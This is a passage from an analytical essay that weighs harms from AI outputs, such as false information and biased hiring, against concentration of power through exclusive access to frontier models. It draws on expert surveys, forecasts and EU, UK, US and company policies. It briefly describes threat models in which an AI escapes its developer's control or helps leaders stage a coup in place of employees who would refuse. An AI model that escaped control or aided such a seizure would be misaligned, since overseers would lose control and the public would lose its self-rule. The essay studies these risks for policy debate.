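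Other researchers decline to rank the two. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. All four had worked on an influential paper about the dangers of large language models. They objected to the letter's emphasis on hypothetical future AI and listed harms they considered real and present. These included synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes the information supply, and the concentration of power among a few people. They treated both as results of the same companies' decisions.

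Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually through society, as electricity did, and argue that if it does, problems such as bias, unreliable information and concentrated power matter far more than superintelligent machines running out of control. They don't rank these problems, but they oppose policies that would limit powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a handful of organizations. When measures against misuse would restrict access, they would rather keep access wide and make society better able to withstand the harm.

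## Why does the order change with the way the question is put?

The Delphi panel put power centralization slightly ahead of false information. In the AI Impacts survey, more researchers were seriously concerned about false information than about authoritarian control or inequality. The two surveys reached different people and asked different questions. Anyone who ranks these risks has to decide which harms are equally bad, how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves, where one risk ends and the next begins, and how far ahead to look. Saeri and colleagues published enough detail for readers to apply some of these choices to the panel's numbers.

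### Which harms count as equally bad

The severity scale has a column for each of ten areas of harm, and harms in the same row count as equally severe. Four of the columns matter most here.

| Level | Toxic or malicious content | Unequal treatment | Democratic norms | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Mildly or moderately offensive content | Noticeable bias at most | Slight irregularities | Under $10,000 |
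| 2 Minor | Hate speech or false narratives reaching thousands | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | Targeted harassment or incitement affecting thousands | Institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Nationwide disinformation, mass radicalization | Apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover | $100 million to $10 billion |
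| 5 Catastrophic | Global breakdown of truth and trust | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | $100 billion or more |

An authoritarian takeover scores 4, the same as a financial loss of $100 million. A coup in the United States, which Davidson gave about a 10% chance, would therefore not count as a catastrophe on this scale unless it had other catastrophic effects or the new rulers became impossible to remove. False information could reach the top level more easily, because enough small financial losses would add up to it.

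The top level also has no upper limit. It includes a million deaths, a worldwide inability to tell what is true, and a dictatorship that never ends. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who agreed had no higher level to choose, so the scale may understate how severe power centralization seems to the people who fear lock-in most. The same problem affects information risks, as one expert thought the loss of a shared reality might need a category above catastrophic.

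Smaller decisions about the scale can also matter. After six experts tried out the survey before it began, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. That left no level for a loss of $50 billion, and one panelist asked where to put such losses. The lower threshold would probably have raised the estimated chance of catastrophe for any risk whose harm is easy to express in money.

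The scale draws on frameworks for describing AI harms, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a related scale to score incidents that have already happened. Scoring a known loss is easier than predicting whether a society will lose its trust in facts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find the thresholds easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual social change, which could lower the scores of slow harms of either kind.

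### How much weight a catastrophe deserves

The average severity score counts a catastrophe as 5 and a substantial harm as 3. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe and an average score of 2.55. The catastrophe contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 of that score, about a tenth. If it counted as 100 instead of 5, it would contribute 5 points out of 7.3.

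The same change can be made to the panel's results. Let *w* be the number that a catastrophe counts for, and leave the other four levels as they are. The scores under business as usual are then

power centralization: 2.57 + 0.180 · *w*

false information: 2.80 + 0.128 · *w*.

When *w*, the value given to the top level, is 5, power centralization leads by 3.47 to 3.44, the published scores. The scores are equal when *w* is about 4.4, so a value of 4.3 would reverse the order. When *w* is 20, power centralization leads by 6.2 to 5.4. If only catastrophe counts, it leads by about 1.4 to 1, though the confidence intervals overlap.

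The weight matters more when the possible outcomes of two risks are distributed very differently. In this invented example, a frequent harm almost always does moderate damage, while a rare one usually does little damage but has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

| Level | Frequent harm | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0% | 60% |
| Minor | 10% | 20% |
| Substantial | 70% | 8% |
| Severe | 19% | 2% |
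| Catastrophic | 1% | 10% |
| **Score if catastrophe counts as 5** | 3.11 | 1.82 |
| **Score if catastrophe counts as 20** | 3.26 | 3.32 |
| **Score if catastrophe counts as 100** | 4.06 | 11.32 |

The frequent harm ranks far higher at the usual weight, but the order reverses when a catastrophe has a weight of about 19. The scale's own thresholds would justify a much higher weight. A substantial financial loss starts at $1 million and a catastrophic one at $100 billion, which is 100,000 times as much. If a substantial loss still counted as 3, a catastrophic one would have to count as 300,000. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on the chance of catastrophe, the number the experts disagreed about most.

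### Many small losses, and losses that would have happened anyway

The experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years, according to MIT FutureTech. That wording leaves open whether to judge single events or add up all the harm. One expert on unequal performance added up losses across the world economy and arrived at more than $100 million. An expert on overreliance considered individual court cases in which lawyers had used made-up citations, and reasoned that each case could easily cost $10,000.

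This ambiguity matters a great deal for false information. If false answers cost each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users an average of $20 a year, the total would reach $100 billion in five years. That would count as a catastrophe on the scale, although hardly anyone would notice the loss. An expert who looked for a single disastrous falsehood could have given the same facts a low score.

Experts also had to decide whether to subtract benefits from harms. One complained that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing overall. When Slattery (2026) announced the study in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo wondered whether AI had increased these risks, or whether people now associate AI with every risk because it is becoming part of everything.

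Counting only the harm that AI adds could lower the scores for both risks. In NPR's test, chatbots passed on fewer false stories than search engines did, so some of the people misled by chatbots might have been misled anyway. Large technology companies were already powerful before they had frontier models. The published results don't show which score would fall further.

### Where one risk ends and another begins

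The experts' comments showed that the score for false information partly reflects scams and propaganda, and that the score for power centralization partly reflects unequal wealth. Someone comparing outputs with access might want to leave these harms out.

Experts may also have counted some of the harm from exclusive access under other categories. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes political strategy, persuasion and hacking, skills that Forethought thinks would help people plan a coup. An expert who feared a coup could have counted it there. Saeri and colleagues printed one comment, about the three largest AI companies selling data to a government for surveillance, under both power centralization and loss of human agency.

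The number of categories can decide the order. Output harm is spread over four of them. Take the panel's 12.8% chance of catastrophe for false information, and suppose that the chance for each of the other three was 5%, about the lowest that the panel's results allow, and that the four risks were independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.872 × 0.95³ ≈ 25%,

which is higher than the 18% for power centralization. But power centralization has a close neighbor too. The panel gave "inequality and unemployment" an 11% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Combining the two on the same assumption gives

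1 − 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 27%.

These risks aren't independent, so the totals are only illustrations. But they show how easily merging or splitting categories could change which risk comes first, even if no expert changes their mind.

### What does "concern" measure?

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. A scenario might deserve concern because it is likely, would be disastrous, or both, and the researchers say their results cannot separate these reasons.

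Suppose a researcher gives widespread false information a 90% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and authoritarian control a 9% chance of doing 100 units. The expected harm is 9 units in each case, so the researcher might reasonably choose "substantial" for both. A policymaker would still want to know the difference, because they would work steadily against the near-certain spread of falsehoods but treat protection against authoritarian control more like insurance. The 86% who were seriously concerned about false information may have been agreeing mainly that it was going to happen, which was easy to predict in late 2023.

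The Delphi study also gives reason not to read "concern" as severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th in the severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks that were prominent in their minds but outside their expertise, or that they cared about something the scale doesn't capture. The difference may also reflect who answered, because only specialists rated each risk's severity.

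### Do specialists exaggerate disasters?

The reliability of a ranking by catastrophe depends on its probability estimates, and people who study a danger may overestimate it. The best-known evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. For months, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, debated the greatest threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

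Debate did little to bring the groups' views closer. In a later project, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them look for the reasons why. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

A gap like this doesn't show who is wrong, and the superforecasters' record on AI is poor. In 2025, Simas Kučinskas and colleagues checked the tournament's short-term predictions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the study found no clear link between people's accuracy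 on short-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected, so the superforecasters' larger error doesn't establish that the pessimists are right about catastrophe.

AI researchers have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. Yet when other respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, their answer was 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, the dates for tasks and occupations should be close.

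Wording can have an even larger effect on small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger's team in which college graduates estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their answers were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. Experts with more training in statistics may be less easily swayed.

The Delphi form may have pushed estimates upward too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide a probability among listed options tend toward an equal split. An equal split over five levels of severity puts 20% on catastrophe, and the panel's highest figure was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues defend their totals as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that margin is wide enough to treat 18% and 1.8% as consistent.

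The order would change if the experts overstated power centralization more than 1.4 times as much as false information. For example, if the true figures were 1.8% rather than 18% for power centralization and 2.6% rather than 12.8% for false information, false information would rank higher. A difference that large is plausible because power centralization has no historical record. But a coup of the kind Forethought describes needs much more advanced AI than false information does. If the experts underestimated how soon such AI will arrive, they may have rated power centralization too low.

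### How far ahead to look, and what can be undone

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon as a compromise. They worried that with three years the experts would think only about existing systems, and that 10 to 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers more useful. Five years is still short for a risk that depends on robot armies. Suppose one risk has a steady 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while another has no chance for five years and then 5% a year. The steady risk ranks higher over five years, with a 10% chance of catastrophe compared with zero, but the delayed risk ranks higher over 15 years, with 40% compared with 26%.

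However, asking about a longer period does not always make power centralization the top concern. Grace and colleagues asked about the next thirty years, and false information still drew the most concern.

The best time to prevent a harm may also be well before it occurs. One Delphi expert chose loss of human control as a top concern because nearly all the chances to avoid the worst outcomes might come in the next five years, even if the outcomes came later. A ranking of harms expected by 2030 would leave out that reason for acting early.

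The order can also depend on the time horizon, because a short one leaves out the later harm from things that are hard to reverse. Suppose that in 2028 a widely used assistant starts giving bad advice and an authoritarian government takes power. The advice does 5 units of harm a year until the developer fixes it after two years, while the government does 1 unit a year for fifty years. By 2030 the advice has done 10 units of harm and the government 2, but the government's total eventually reaches 50.

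The Delphi scale includes permanence for only some harms. Its levels of environmental damage run from reversible to irreversible, and lock-in appears at the top of the column for democratic norms. The columns for toxic content and discrimination don't include reversibility.

Harm from AI outputs can be permanent. A developer can correct a model in a day, but that does not bring back someone who died after taking its advice, and the women and children in Grok's images cannot recall every copy. Concentrated power can also be temporary, as when Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview nearly disappeared within a month. Lock-in deserves special weight because it could also remove people's ability to correct other mistakes, but most concentrated access never leads to it.

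### Do people suffering now have a stronger claim?

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Gebru and her colleagues objected to the attention given to hypothetical future AI when identifiable people were already being hurt. Many people share the intuition behind this, which the ethicist Albert Jonsen called the "rule of rescue" in 1986. They feel a strong duty to save a particular person in danger, even when the same money could save more lives elsewhere.

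We have better reasons to favor present victims than the fact that we can see them. Their injuries are certain, whereas a predicted coup may never happen. A company whose product is hurting someone has a responsibility to stop the harm, which is different from a general duty to make the future safer. Biased systems also often hurt people who are already disadvantaged, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off would give that harm more weight.

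The economist Frank Ramsey made the classic case against favoring the present in 1928, when he called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones. On this view, a future harm may deserve less weight because it is less certain, but not because it comes later. A forecast already includes that uncertainty, so reducing the weight again would count it twice. If lock-in lasted for generations, most of its victims would be not yet born, and their claims would be as strong as anyone's.

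Identifiability also strengthens the case for output harm less than it first seems to, because some victims can't be identified. The man with bromide poisoning was a known patient with a hospital record. But if a hiring model leads to 20,000 fewer selections from a group, nobody can say which applicants would otherwise have been selected. They are statistical victims, much like the possible victims of a future coup, except that they have already been harmed.

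Philosophers also disagree about adding up small losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined a television technician suffering painful electric shocks, whose rescue would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. He argued that we should rescue the technician however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious. Someone who agrees would deny that a billion people losing $20 a year is a catastrophe. They would rank much of the everyday harm from false answers lower but keep the poisoned man, the wrongly accused Dutch parents and the victims of a dictatorship near the top. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's losses, would still count the billion small ones.

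How much extra weight present harm would need depends on the other choices. In the invented example above, where catastrophe counts as 100, the frequent harm would need almost three times as much weight to equal the rare one.

### How much effort could change

The largest risk is not always the best one to work on. Suppose a given budget could reduce the chance of catastrophe from power centralization by one percentage point, or from false information by two. The money would do more good if it were spent on reducing the risk from false information, even though the panel considered power centralization more likely to end in catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues cite the international risk management standard ISO 31000 as advising organizations to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. That rule works well only if effort is about equally effective against every risk.

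The Delphi study did not cover tractability, and its two scenarios provide only limited evidence about it. Pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by 7 points for power centralization and by about 3 to 8 points for false information, so it is unclear which risk would respond better. Saeri and colleagues add that larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting points, which leave more room to fall.

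If ordinary measures do little to reduce a risk, it may need different measures rather than less attention. Saeri and colleagues mention restrictions on deployment, pauses in frontier development, and helping society adapt. They did not examine side effects, such as the extra power that restrictions give to those exempt from them.

Remedies for output harm are also easier to test. Karvonen and Marks could measure how much their changes reduced bias in hiring decisions, and anyone can ask a chatbot about bixonimania again. A rule meant to prevent an AI-enabled coup cannot be tested this way, because years without a coup could mean either that the rule worked or that nobody had planned one.

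## Which of the two do governments and companies act on, and does one crowd out the other?

Laws, budgets and company policies are a useful check on surveys because they commit someone to spending money or accepting limits. Most rules written for frontier models deal with a third group of risks: weapons, large-scale hacking and AI that escapes human control. Older laws on discrimination, privacy and defamation cover some of the harm from AI outputs. Hardly any rules limit what a developer or government may do with a model that nobody else can use.

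### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

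Discrimination, false or hateful content and concentration of power appear only as examples for companies to consider when they look for further systemic risks. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the company makes the first judgment about that. The company must then define measurable capability levels for each of the four named risks, including at least one level that its model hasn't reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

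Earlier drafts of the code gave bias more weight. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) complained that the third draft had moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one. Two of them belonged to the working group on the code, and the third had helped write the AI Act. The three blamed corporate pressure, and argued that a risk can be systemic just because so many people use a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act itself refers to international agreement on the risk of harmful bias. The final code requires companies to look for such risks, but they can conclude that none qualifies as systemic.

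The disagreement is about what "specific to" the most advanced models means. Old and weak models also state falsehoods and judge people unfairly, so a strict reader would exclude these harms even if newer models spread them further. By the same test, concentrated access to frontier capabilities is a stronger candidate for the compulsory list, because it wouldn't exist without a gap between the best models and the rest. But a company that reported this risk would have to describe its own position as dangerous.

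Other parts of the AI Act deal with discrimination directly. The Act treats AI used in hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk, and requires developers to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also bans, with narrow exceptions, the use of biometric data to infer someone's race. That ban has applied since February 2025, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. European lawmakers have therefore addressed biased judgments, but an applicant whom a hiring model treats unfairly in 2026 has to rely mainly on older equality and data protection law.

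### Britain's AI institute drops bias

The British government stated its priorities more bluntly on February 14, 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study the most serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would look for ways to stop people from making abuse images with AI. The institute's remit therefore still included some harm from AI outputs, provided that the harm was also a crime.

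The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among the experts who objected. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition, and through its work on methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy (Kyle, 2025).

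In 2023, the government offered up to £400,000 when it launched the challenge and gave the institute's forerunner £100 million. The ratio of 250 to 1 exaggerates the difference, because regulators also spend money on discrimination and the £100 million had to pay for expensive technical staff. But new money was unevenly divided well before the government changed the institute's name.

Under its new remit, the institute also continued some research on what models say, including falsehoods that might help someone manipulate voters. Its researchers helped run the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, which appeared five months after the change and also checked how accurate the models' claims were.

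### American instructions on misinformation and "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove all references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risks, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a database of AI policies. The guide is voluntary, so the revision does not free any company from a legal duty, but many organizations use it as a checklist. More than a year later, the online version of the guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), still had a notice that a revision was in progress.

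On the same day, President Trump signed his order on the language models that federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

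The administration removed "misinformation" from one document while demanding truthful models in another, an order. Both instructions concern the content of outputs, but they reflect a different view of where the distortion comes from. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. The order condemns discrimination by race or sex, which would cover the hiring models that favored Black candidates and women in Karvonen and Marks' tests. It also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it objects to, which may make agencies reluctant to pay for tests for bias against Black people and women.

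A supplier that breaks the rules and fails to correct the problem has to pay to remove its model. In December, White House budget director Vought (2025) gave agencies detailed instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Hickok (2026) criticized the instructions because suppliers can evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, where a government's exclusive capabilities would matter most.

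The Action Plan addressed one form of access concentration. It encouraged open-weight models so that startups wouldn't depend on a closed provider, and proposed ways for startups and academics to get more computing power. But it left release decisions to developers, and the June 2026 executive order later gave the government a way to see some models before anyone else outside the company.

Competition authorities have looked at power centralization in its wider, economic sense. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. Two months later, the British competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation. Both inquiries were about markets, and neither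 examined what a company's leaders might do with an unreleased model.

### What state laws require about internal use

California went further with SB 53, which makes large developers send the state summaries of internal risks. It also requires them to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework has to cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation, reports that the public can't request them because the law exempts them from the state's public records act.

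The law's definition of catastrophe determines what these documents have to mention. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to it by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

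California's $1 billion damage threshold is a hundredth of the Delphi panel's $100 billion, but the law's definition still leaves out most of both risks compared here. Small losses from false answers wouldn't count, however many people suffered them, because they don't come from one incident. Unfair rejections by a hiring model wouldn't count either. An executive's use of a private model to plan a coup could also fall outside the definition, because its second route requires an absence of human oversight and the executive would be supervising the model. The law also excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so it does little to constrain a president who claims legal authority for his actions.

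It also builds in a test of marginal risk, by excluding dangerous information that people could find in much the same form without AI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, so it should cover internal use much as California's does, with similar gaps. It will give a second state the power to ask developers about unreleased models, which most governments can't do.

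### Which risks trigger action inside the companies?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that calls for added safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. These safeguards can include tighter security or limits on what the public can ask.

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Automated AI research | Persuasion or manipulation | Falsehoods or bias |
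|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, removed in 2025 | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | No formal threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, and the company rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" risk in that category. When OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, it said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. The new framework tracks a risk only if it meets several conditions, including that the risk is measurable and that the harm is severe and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions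 of dollars in damage.

A slow change in public opinion, even a large one, fits these conditions badly. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that persuasion can at least be measured. Google DeepMind made the opposite choice to OpenAI five months later, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies had access to much the same research, so the difference probably reflects what each thinks such a framework is for.

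All three companies also test their models for false statements and publish some results on bias. Those results can lead to more training, but a poor score doesn't trigger the precautions in the frameworks.

The thresholds for automated AI research come closest to addressing concentrated access, since a company whose model reached one might be able to widen its lead. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress fast enough to upset the global balance of power. But these thresholds are based on what a model can do, regardless of who controls it. They also didn't decide the most important access question of 2026, which was whether to release Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic said when it announced the model that its framework did not require withholding it.

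None of the three frameworks has a threshold or a procedure for a seizure of power by the company's own leaders, but OpenAI and Anthropic address the risk in other documents. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, take illegitimate control of society. This instruction addresses the mechanism that worries Forethought, because AI could replace employees who might once have refused such an order. But the constitution applies to the general models that Anthropic offers widely, and the company could train a different model without it.

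An unusual provision in the EU code bears on the same problem. It requires signatories to protect their models against insider threats, which it defines to include hostile acts by "senior management". But these protections are meant to prevent theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release, so they would stop an executive who tried to copy a model in secret more easily than one who had permission to use it.

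### What the world's largest companies acknowledge

Most large companies use AI without building frontier models. *Unmitigated?*, by Saeri and colleagues, examines what 200 large companies say publicly about AI's risks. The researchers took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 of the next 900. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model compared each relevant passage with the Repository's 24 risk categories, and people checked the result for every company and risk. The researchers invited companies to correct errors, but only 16 responded.

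A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized publicly that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies | Estimated share of the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| Toxic content | 9% | 1.8% |
| Unequal performance | 4% | 1.3% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% |
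| No AI risk of any kind | 32% | 62% |

Discrimination was the most widely acknowledged of the 24 risks. The count of zero for power centralization covers all of the top 100, while the figure for the top 1,000 is an estimate with a margin of error that reaches 2.7%. Across all the risks, companies' statements had no clear relationship with the Delphi panel's severity ratings (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

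Companies did report some catastrophic risks, with 35% of the top 100 mentioning weapons or cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues note that businesses tend to report the risks that affect their own finances and leave out those whose harm falls on the public. A cyberattack can ruin a company, for example, and a biased hiring system can get it sued. Concentrated power is an extreme case of a risk to the public, because the company that gains it may profit. A lawyer would also probably advise a company against admitting to concentrating power in its annual report, because an antitrust authority might read it.

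The results for AI developers follow this pattern. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination, two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals, and none acknowledged power centralization. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly traded when the researchers drew it up. Amodei has written openly about the danger of AI companies seizing power, so Anthropic might have acknowledged that risk.

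Companies can also acknowledge a risk without reducing it. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some measure to manage AI risks, but rarely explained which risk it was for. The figures show that company leaders are familiar with discrimination as a risk, but not that companies have made their systems fairer, or that a company that publishes nothing is doing nothing.

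### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about AI catastrophe have drawn attention away from the people AI is already hurting. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, is one of the best-known statements of this view. It argued that such talk suits technology companies and makes existing harms harder to regulate. The claim became common enough that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) includes it among the arguments it analyzes.

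Critics reason that journalists, officials and donors have limited time, and that human extinction may get more than its share of attention because it makes a more dramatic story than a rejected job application. They add that companies have reasons to encourage this, since the story makes their products sound powerful and directs regulators towards systems that don't exist yet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

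Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its present effects, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. Participants then rated how much various AI risks concerned them.

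The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as biased or false outputs. If the headlines had substantially reduced concern about present harms, an experiment of this size should have detected it. In all three experiments, participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

However, a few headlines are a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and the researchers measured concern soon after people had read them. Participants could also say they were very concerned about both risks, whereas a ministry that hires ten biosecurity experts can't spend the same money on ten specialists in discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding,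 expertise and regulators' attention.

The experiments also did not compare harmful outputs with concentrated access. Their headlines about catastrophe described threats to humanity, and someone can worry about a few companies controlling the best models without expecting extinction.

### Evidence from money and legislation

The best evidence for the critics comes from Britain. The government removed bias from the remit of its best-funded AI institute and said the institute would concentrate on more serious risks, which was a direct choice between the two kinds of work within one organization. But the risks it emphasized were mainly weapons and crime. It also mentioned bias together with freedom of speech, a few days after the American vice president had told a summit in Paris that AI must stay free of ideological bias. Politics may have influenced the decision as much as fear of catastrophe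 did.

Elsewhere, work on output harm lost support for reasons that had little to do with fears of AI catastrophe. In April 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced that it had canceled grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on misinformation and on diversity. In Europe, Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that a participant at a workshop on the code of practice had defended looser requirements by saying that Europe mustn't miss out on innovation, an argument that would favor fewer rules on any risk.

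Attention to the two kinds of risk has also risen and fallen at the same time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and told agencies to prevent AI from discriminating in areas such as housing and public benefits. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office. In California, by contrast, the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and new state rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect two days later. In October he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for users at risk of suicide.

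These cases suggest that a government's general willingness to regulate AI matters more than competition between the risks. But there are only a handful of them, and nobody knows what California or Britain would have done without the debate about extinction. A better test would compare hearings, staff and grants before and after a burst of publicity, such as the one in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Researchers would also have to work out whether the money for catastrophic risks came from a shared budget, since a donor who gives to biosecurity might never have given to a project on hiring bias.

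Fear of catastrophe concentrates access more directly, because it is the main reason for withholding models. The law may therefore neglect the risk of concentrated access more because some measures against other dangers create it than because those dangers distract lawmakers.

Neglecting present harms could also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity by weakening the political and social systems that have to respond to them. For example, people who no longer trust accurate information might ignore a real warning about an engineered virus. The paper proposes such mechanisms and calls for estimates of how likely they are, but gives none. If the effect is large, even a regulator worried only about catastrophe would have reason to care how often chatbots mislead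 people.
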